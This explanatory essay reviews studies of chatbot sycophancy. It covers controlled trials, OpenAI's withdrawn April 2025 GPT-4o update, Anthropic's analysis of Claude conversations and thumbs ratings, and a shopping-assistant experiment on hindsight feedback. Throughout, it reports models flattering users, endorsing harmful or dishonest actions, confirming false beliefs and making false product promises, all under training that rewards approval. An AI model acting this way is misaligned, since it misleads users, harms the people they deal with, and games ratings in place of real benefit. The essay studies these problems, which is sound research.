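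ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students who used a chatbot for 12 weeks had lower anxiety than students in face-to-face group therapy. Students who felt a stronger working bond with the chatbot used it more, and this bond was indirectly associated with improvement, so how students felt about the chatbot may have partly indicated how much it helped them. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, the researchers still see it mainly as an addition to other care or an early step before it.

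| Control group | What the difference measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | The chatbot, plus attention and the expectation of help | Shroff, Xi |
| Children's books | The chatbot, beyond the effect of receiving something | Yesil |
| Chatbot conversation about a hobby | Discussing a problem and getting advice on it, beyond ordinary conversation | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Group therapy | Whether the chatbot does better than human help | ReachMD |
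| Chatbot conversation about the same problem, without advice | The advice itself | None of these trials |

The hobby group helps separate the effect of advice from the lift in mood that any friendly conversation would bring. But everyone in that trial talked to GPT-4o, so it can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. Well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect, but confirming this would require knowing how well-being would have changed over those weeks without any conversation.

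GPT-4o also gave the hobby group advice, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people said they had followed them. The advice groups differed from the hobby group both in spending 20 minutes dwelling on a problem and in receiving advice about it. If dwelling on the problem made people feel worse and the advice made them feel better, the two effects could have canceled out. Adding a group that discussed its problems with a chatbot that only listened and asked questions would help separate these effects.

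## Trials that compare flattering with neutral AI advice

The trial that compared personal advice with talk about hobbies randomized what people discussed. Other researchers have tested more directly whether approval is a guide to benefit, by randomizing a chatbot trait that tends to raise ratings. If satisfied users are better off than dissatisfied ones, they may simply have had easier problems. Giving a random half of participants a chatbot with the trait lets researchers check whether any rise in ratings comes with better outcomes. If ratings rise but those participants end up worse off, the trait has produced a reversal.

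Sycophancy suits these trials because people often like agreement, and a developer can make a model more sycophantic without improving its advice. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The results apply only to approval gained through sycophancy. Clearer explanations might also raise ratings, and they might well help users.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

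Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done or plans to do:

endorsement rate = answers that endorse the action ÷ (answers that endorse it + answers that reject it)

On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the community had blamed, so the human rate of siding with the writer was zero. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases. They also endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful, dishonest or illegal actions. Cheng and colleagues summarize these results as models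 affirming users 49 percent more often than people do, apparently meaning percentage points.

Endorsement can be hard to spot. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model's answer was that the pretense, though unconventional, seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship beyond money.

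The rate leaves out answers that neither endorse nor reject the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to ordinary advice questions counted. The models still endorsed far more than people did when the researchers counted in other ways. The human baseline is also debatable. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng accepted the main findings but questioned the method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues conceded in their published response that no single human baseline is ideal. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and they don't know whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often.

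### Arguments with other people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one condition and as the opposite in the other.

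The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the sycophantic version, in points on scales of about seven points.

| Measure | Imagined disputes (first experiment) | Imagined disputes (second experiment) | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
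| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Sense of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Sycophantic replies raised every measure of approval, but they also made people less willing to apologize, make amends or change their own behavior. Participants with imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault in the message, compared with three quarters of the others.

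A friendlier tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who believed a human had written the reply rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups equally. People also described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one, so they don't seem to have discounted its praise.

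These experiments do not establish a reversal, because the comparison chatbot condemned people whatever they had done instead of responding neutrally. The condemnation could have lowered the chatbot's ratings and pushed people toward apologizing, so some of the difference in the table may come from it rather than from the sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

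It is also unclear who should have apologized. In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community had at least blamed the person whose role participants took. No one had judged the real conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous ones. Someone whose friend treated them badly isn't necessarily better off for apologizing. Because the researchers asked about intentions right after the conversation, the experiments also can't show whether participants later made up with the other person or regretted not doing so.

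### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* has a better comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to agree with users. For the neutral version, they used a second pass through a language model to remove any affirming language from the replies, because ordinary models tend to be sycophantic without being told to. All versions had the same instructions about tone.

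In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to the sycophantic chatbot, the neutral one, one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. About 16 percent of them did not complete all 12, and this rate was similar for each chatbot.

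Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one found it more helpful and understanding, felt better after each conversation, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it over the weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

Few of the later outcomes differed between the two groups. Sycophancy had no detectable effect on how well people felt understood by others (d = −0.08) or on their intellectual humility, meaning their readiness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). It also didn't make participants rate themselves more favorably against the average person. But participants in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

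Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people compare their conversations with the chatbot to their conversations with other humans. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounts for 41 percent of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on social satisfaction. However, the researchers randomized which chatbot people used, not the size of the gap, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction.

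The researchers ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people to test another possible explanation, that the sycophantic chatbot turned users against the people they had argued with. One conversation with it did not make users blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This result also gives some reason to suspect that the disapproving chatbot caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, though the two teams asked different questions.

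### What people said they liked

In another of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent of them, compared with a third in an even split.

People who picked the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often cited its objectivity.

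A further study of 391 people had a similar result. Participants felt that the sycophantic chatbot gave them much more recognition (d = 0.73) and emotional support (d = 0.54) than the neutral one, but hardly any more practical information (d = 0.07). When users call a conversation helpful, they may partly mean that it made them feel understood. If so, developers who use these ratings to judge the advice will overestimate its quality.

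### When more sycophancy stops raising approval

More sycophancy doesn't always raise approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. For each decision, people said which way they were leaning and then decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Each person went through all three conditions, on different decisions.

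People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The more sycophantic one reduced them by less, although the difference between the two chatbots was not always statistically significant. People therefore preferred the chatbot that helped them at least as much as the other.

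The ordinary chatbot also pulled people away from their initial leaning by raising points they might have missed. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and this result surprised most of them, since 82 percent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

These results may be consistent with those of Ibrahim and colleagues, because the two experiments used baseline chatbots with different levels of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was already about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models they tested. Of the considerations it raised, 62 percent favored the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic version. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, removed the affirming language from their neutral chatbot.

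In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One version was told to put accuracy above agreement, one had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the version with no special instructions.

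In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. But participants' ratings came from discussions of contested opinions, where nobody could check who was right, so they don't show that people knowingly preferred errors. The accuracy-first version's instructions changed both what it said and how it said it, so people may also have disliked the way it expressed disagreement.

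Naveed and Fain also asked 198 other people to improve emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails got slightly better with every version. A language model graded the final drafts, and the scores did not differ significantly between versions. The accuracy-first version, which had received lower ratings, therefore showed no measured advantage in improving writing. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors, so better feedback may have had little to improve.

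Together, these experiments suggest that approval rises with sycophancy up to roughly the level of today's ordinary chatbots, then levels off or falls, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. If so, developers would gain little in ratings by making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, but they could still lose ratings by making it less so.

### A task with a measurable result

Scoring people on a task can settle whether sycophancy makes advice less useful, which self-reports can't do. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix two faulty machine learning programs, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. The highly sycophantic chatbot went along with students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other tended to correct them.

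With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed 49 percent of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5 percent, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and only 7 of the 24 students noticed a difference related to agreement.

The chatbots differed greatly in benefit but not clearly in approval, so the ratings failed to identify the better chatbot but didn't favor the worse one. Students had some idea of how they had done, since they believed their program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot. Asking students about the result was more informative here than asking them about the chatbot.

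Results varied widely between students, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. The researchers encouraged students to start from their own theories about the faults, which gave the sycophantic chatbot errors to endorse. A language model with access to the solutions also identified each student's wrong beliefs for both chatbots. An ordinary chatbot would often lack that information, so it couldn't correct students as reliably as the non-sycophantic chatbot did.

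| Study | Approval measure | Outcome | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality, trust, wish to return | Sense of being right, willingness to repair | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week study | Helpfulness, feeling understood by the chatbot | Humility, feeling understood by people, social satisfaction | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Which chatbot to continue with | None | Not applicable |
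| Conlon and Schwardmann | Usefulness, enjoyment, wish to reuse | Errors on questions with a right answer | Yes |
| Naveed and Fain | Respect, satisfaction, trust | Quality of emails | No |
| Bo and colleagues | Helpfulness, reliability, enjoyment | Performance of the repaired program | Yes |

### How close the three-week study comes to a reversal

Of these experiments, the three-week study comes closest to showing that users prefer the chatbot that benefits them less. A developer choosing between its chatbots by users' ratings would pick the sycophantic one, even though the neutral one was better for the same users' satisfaction with other people.

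However, the difference in social satisfaction is less than a fifth of a point. With an effect of this size, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The researchers had registered it in advance, but not as one of the four main outcomes for which they made predictions. Three of those four, including humility and feeling understood by other people, showed no difference. The fourth, people's preference for asking the chatbot for advice over friends and family, was stronger with the sycophantic chatbot (d = 0.19), but this preference is closer to approval than to benefit. A study that measures many outcomes will sometimes find a difference in one of them by chance, so the social satisfaction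 result needs to be replicated in a study where it is the main outcome.

Every outcome was also self-reported. Someone who has grown used to effortless agreement may rate a dinner with friends lower even if it went just as well. That could still be a loss, since enjoying time with friends is part of a good life, but it would be different from having worse friendships.

Finally, the researchers produced the sycophancy with a prompt, which makes the comparison clean because the versions differ in little besides agreement. An assistant that becomes sycophantic through training on ratings might flatter less obviously, or might also improve in other ways. The experiment therefore estimates how sycophancy affects users, but it can't show whether training on approval would make them worse off overall.

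### Whether comfort is itself a benefit

One reply is that comfort is also a benefit. Someone who talks about a bad week may want to feel understood, and a chatbot that achieves this has helped. There is no good reason to exclude comfort from realized benefit, and people are the best source on how they feel.

The three-week study supports part of this reply. Throughout the study, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. But their emotional well-being in the rest of their lives was no different from that of people with the neutral or challenging chatbot. Feeling understood by other people usually goes along with wider benefits, such as greater humility and closer relationships, but the researchers found none of these here. The pleasant conversations may also have done slight harm elsewhere.

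The topics may have made comfort look less valuable than it usually is. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something questionable, because uncritical support is most likely to cause harm there. Reassurance might help much more when someone is grieving or blames themselves for something that wasn't their fault, and it wouldn't be sycophantic because it would be warranted.

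A chatbot may also be able to comfort people without endorsing what they did. It could acknowledge that an argument was painful and still ask how it looked to the other person. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often than the disapproving one did. None of these experiments included a chatbot that was warm about users' feelings and candid about their actions, so it isn't known how much less users would be comforted by such a chatbot, or approve of it, than a flattering one.

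Comforting advice may also harm people other than the user. A user who feels vindicated after an argument may be glad of the conversation for years, while the friend who was owed an apology never gets one. The friend doesn't rate the chatbot, so user ratings can miss this harm.

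## Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT and Claude

The controlled trials of sycophancy do not show what happens when a company trains a widely used assistant on its users' ratings. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the new version in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model was too sycophantic. Anthropic has since compared users' ratings of its assistant, Claude, with signs in the same conversations that users had adopted false beliefs or regretted something they had done.

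### A new reward for GPT-4o

The April update to GPT-4o added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI (2025) explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each reward affects what the model learns.

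The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Reducing the primary reward's weight can change which answer wins, even if it still counts for more than the thumbs reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the primary reward and 5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary reward makes up 90 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3, but if it makes up 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

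OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights, and they differ in how firmly they attribute the problem to the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted the week of the withdrawal, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI's teams also found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In the longer of its two accounts, OpenAI is more cautious, saying that the thumbs data likely amplified the problem but that the signal is often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

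To find out how much the thumbs reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same model with all the other changes but without that reward. OpenAI reported no such test in either post, so the episode suggests that training on thumbs ratings makes a model sycophantic but can't show how large the effect is.

### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions, checked its safety, and had expert staff talk to it. The company also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. In the test, it looked at thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how people used the product.

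The model generally did well on the fixed tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety checks mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. This was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to test it. A model trained to earn more thumbs up will probably earn more of them, whether it has become more useful or more flattering.

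Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if that discussion happened outside the formal testing. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had a specific warning and gave the ratings more weight.

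OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Complaints and withdrawal

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

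Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

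The episode shows that a developer can regret releasing a model that did well on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits. It does not show that users were worse off with the version they preferred, because OpenAI reported no user outcomes. Nobody compared the decisions or well-being of people who had the new version with those of people who had the old one.

The complaints don't fill this gap, since they were also immediate reactions. They came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have had little in common with the people in the A/B test. Most users may have liked the update until the end. It is also possible that many who liked it at first would have tired of it within a month, as people did with the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

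There is some evidence that ChatGPT seriously harmed users during this period. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases make it plausible that excessive validation is dangerous for some users. But the update was available for only a few days, and some of the crises happened at other times. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

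### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users opt in to trying new models early, and block a release over problems with a model's behavior even if the A/B test results were good. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice that people like at first and later regret, but a satisfied user can still be wrong about whether the advice helped.

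OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that by August the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment. The post doesn't describe either in detail. OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

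Return visits would not have caught the April problem, since the sycophantic version did well on them. More visits may even indicate worse outcomes for some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 users by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. As in the maternal health trial, heavy use was not a sign of benefit, though lonely people may use a chatbot more in the first place.

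For GPT-5, released the same month, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an average sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

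This is good evidence that a developer can train against a fault it knows how to measure. It doesn't show that GPT-5's advice left people better off, and a sycophancy score doesn't measure other ways of winning undeserved approval, such as sounding certain about a doubtful diagnosis. OpenAI also continued to train GPT-5's router, which sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, partly on which responses users preferred.

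Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold, much as participants in some of the controlled trials gave lower ratings to less sycophantic chatbots. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to pursue high ratings even if it knows that flattery raises them.

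### Signs of harm in conversations with Claude

OpenAI had users' ratings but no data on outcomes. Sharma and colleagues, two researchers from Anthropic and two from outside it, looked for evidence of outcomes in the conversations. They presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

They looked at three ways a conversation can leave someone worse off by the person's own standards. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as that a technical glitch proves someone is spying on the user. It might replace the user's values, for example by declaring a partner toxic and telling the user to leave. Or it might take over an action that should express what the user thinks, such as by writing a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

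A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what happened after the chat, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to such harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe potential was rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

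To compare potential with approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each kind of conversation they calculated:

positivity rate = thumbs up ÷ (thumbs up + thumbs down)

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher positivity rate than the average rated conversation. This was true for all three kinds of potential, and the pattern was similar across topics. The approval measure is the thumbs rating, and the outcome measure is a language model's judgment of the transcript. Both measures cover the same people, but the outcome measure assesses potential for harm rather than actual harm.

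### False beliefs and regretted messages

The most informative ratings come from the few conversations with signs that the harm had happened. In the December sample, about 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

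In a cluster of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted accounts of their lives, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most continued to hold these beliefs. In another cluster of about 50, people had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, and the researchers' summary of these cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

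The ratings split the same way. In the rated sample, users still rated conversations positively more often than average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't really their own.

Part of the contrast comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified these cases. They often recognized a harmful action by the user's regret, and people who have just written that Claude made them do something stupid will rarely give it a thumbs up. Users who sent a message drafted by Claude and were happy with it would not have counted. The signs of a false belief, by contrast, included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to praise. The ratings could simply mean that people rate a conversation poorly when they feel that something went wrong,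 whether or not it did. They don't show that people generally turn against advice once they have acted on it.

This limits what developers can gain by asking for feedback later. Someone who regrets a message can report it the next day, but a person who wrongly believes that a colleague is plotting against them may give the same high rating after a year because they still think Claude was right. A person who followed ChatGPT's legal advice and gave up a fence they were entitled to build could also go on thinking the advice was good.

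Training on later ratings could favor harms that people don't notice. Suppose two versions of an assistant each advise 100 people, who rate it a month later. Version A drafts messages that 10 people regret sending, and those 10 give it a thumbs down. Version B convinces 20 people of something false about a colleague, and only the 2 who find out give it a thumbs down. If everyone else gives a thumbs up, A's ratings are 90 percent positive and B's are 98 percent, although B harmed twice as many people. To detect the other 18 cases, a developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the user believes, such as a fact-check by someone else.

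### Who leaves a rating

People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't, and most never explain why they rated one conversation and not another. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate especially helpful or especially bad conversations, so the sample probably contains too many of both.

Two groups of users can be equally satisfied but give different ratings if satisfied users in one group are more likely to leave a thumbs up. In a made-up example, 1,000 people ask Claude a quick question about a relationship and another 1,000 confide in it for hours. In each group, 600 are satisfied and 400 aren't, and 4 percent of the dissatisfied leave a thumbs down. Among the satisfied, 2 percent of those who asked a quick question leave a thumbs up, but 4 percent of those who confided in Claude do so out of gratitude. The quick questions get 12 thumbs up and 16 down, or 43 percent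 positive, while the long conversations get 24 up and 16 down, or 60 percent positive.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in every topic, so the mix of topics can't explain their result. Differences between people discussing the same topic could still explain it, as in this example.

Selection also makes changes over time hard to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Claude may have behaved differently, or people may have trusted it with more personal matters. But as models improve, users also have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common in overall use.

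A more basic problem is that nobody rated an alternative answer. A person who asks whether their partner is manipulative and hears "yes" may click thumbs up, but they might have done the same after a thoughtful answer that left the question open. The ratings come from different people in different conversations, so they can't show that users prefer the more harmful of two answers to the same question. OpenAI's A/B test did compare two versions of a model, but it didn't record what happened to users afterwards.

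The classifications are also uncertain. Opus 4.5 was within one severity level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so if a user reported in a new chat that Claude's advice had ended or saved a friendship, they could not connect that report with the user's earlier rating.

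### Testing a preference model

Developers more often train assistants on a preference model's scores than directly on thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether such a model favors disempowering answers, such as a flat verdict on a moral question that users could have worked out for themselves.

The researchers began with 3,600 invented conversations, each ending in a message that might draw a disempowering answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or to say what to do. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew disempowering answers from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering.

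The test used best-of-n sampling, in which the preference model scores n of the answers and the highest-scoring one is selected. If the model tends to score disempowering answers higher, they should be selected more often as n grows, because there are more of them to choose from. Sharma and colleagues compared the preference model with two artificial selectors, one that picked a disempowering answer whenever there was one and one that avoided them whenever possible.

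Suppose 40 percent of the answers to every question are disempowering. With n = 4, the selector that favors disempowering answers has at least one to pick 87 percent of the time. The selector that avoids them picks one only if all four are disempowering, which happens about 3 percent of the time. A preference model that favors neither kind picks a disempowering answer 40 percent of the time, whatever n is.

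Selecting answers by the real preference model's score did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers, even though Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The model could still have favored disempowering answers to some questions and disfavored them for others, with the two effects canceling out in the average.

At first sight, then, the trained preference model was safer than raw ratings, which were higher for conversations with potential for harm. The difference may be due to who does the rating. Interconnects, a publication about AI, argues that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A user who asks whether they were right to shout at their brother has a stake in the answer that a hired labeler doesn't. Consistent with this, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's primary reward restrained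 sycophancy until user ratings and other changes weakened that reward.

But the two results from Claude are not directly comparable. The thumbs came from different people having different conversations, while the preference model chose between answers to the same message. Users might also have been indifferent if they had seen several answers side by side. A fairer test would be to train one preference model on users' thumbs and another on labelers' comparisons, then have both choose from the same answers.

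The flat result is also less certain than it looks. The prompts were artificial, and Opus 4.5 sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. It also classified answers with identical advice differently because one of them added a phrase such as "but you know best". Such random errors tend to hide a preference, so the preference model may have had a slight leaning that the test missed. Full training can put much more optimization pressure on a slight leaning than choosing the best of 32 answers does.

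## A shopping assistant trained on ratings given before or after the outcome

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of training on immediate approval than OpenAI's April update or the ratings of Claude do. They trained copies of the same language model on buyers' ratings of shopping advice, and varied whether buyers gave the ratings before or after learning what they had bought. The first version of the paper came out in January 2025, and the final version appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings* of ACL, a language technology conference.

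### The simulated shop

In each scenario, a shop offers three versions of a product, such as three televisions. Each has a price and eight features. The assistant can look up whether an item has or lacks each feature, though some features are unspecified. The buyer sees at most the prices, so they have to ask the assistant about features. They have one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios they also want the cheapest item that meets it. After the conversation, they choose one of the three items or nothing.

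During training, Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the buyers. It had a different chatbot conversation at each of two stores and chose the store with the more satisfactory service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons and used 10,000 of them to train two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. They tested the assistants on 1,200 other scenarios.

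The simulated buyer gave immediate feedback by comparing the stores before it learned whether the item met the requirement, and hindsight feedback by comparing them afterward. Liang and colleagues call this second kind partial hindsight, because a buyer normally finds out only about the item they bought. They also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the buyer all the information.

They scored each outcome with a utility U:

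- U = 0 if the buyer buys nothing
- U = −1 if the item fails the requirement
- U = lowest price of a suitable item ÷ price paid, if the item meets the requirement

Paying $500 when a $400 item would have met the need scores 0.8. A missing feature lowers the score much more than a high price does. Televisions in the experiment cost between about $900 and $1,900, so someone who buys the most expensive set when the cheapest would have met the need still scores nearly 0.5. The researchers assigned the requirement and made it absolute, though a real buyer might rather have a cheap television without 8K than pay twice as much. They also chose to set zero as the score for buying nothing, rather than for shopping without an assistant.

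### Why hindsight removes the reward for false promises

In slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues' definitions of foresight and hindsight value are:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and z is the buyer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility the buyer can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. b stands for the buyer's beliefs, and P is the prediction of a world model, a system that simulates outcomes from its own information w. In the experiment, the world model was also a language model, and leaving the conversation out of its prompt keeps it independent.

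The buyer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they buy. So the assistant's words still affect the hindsight value, but only through the buyer's decision. They no longer affect how good the purchase looks to the person rating it.

In the television example, the set is worth +1 with 8K and −1 without it. A false promise had a foresight value of 0.9, and an honest answer had a foresight value of 0. If the world model gives the set a 30 percent chance of having 8K, the hindsight value of the false promise is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The honest answer now scores higher, because the buyer doesn't buy the set and its value stays at 0.

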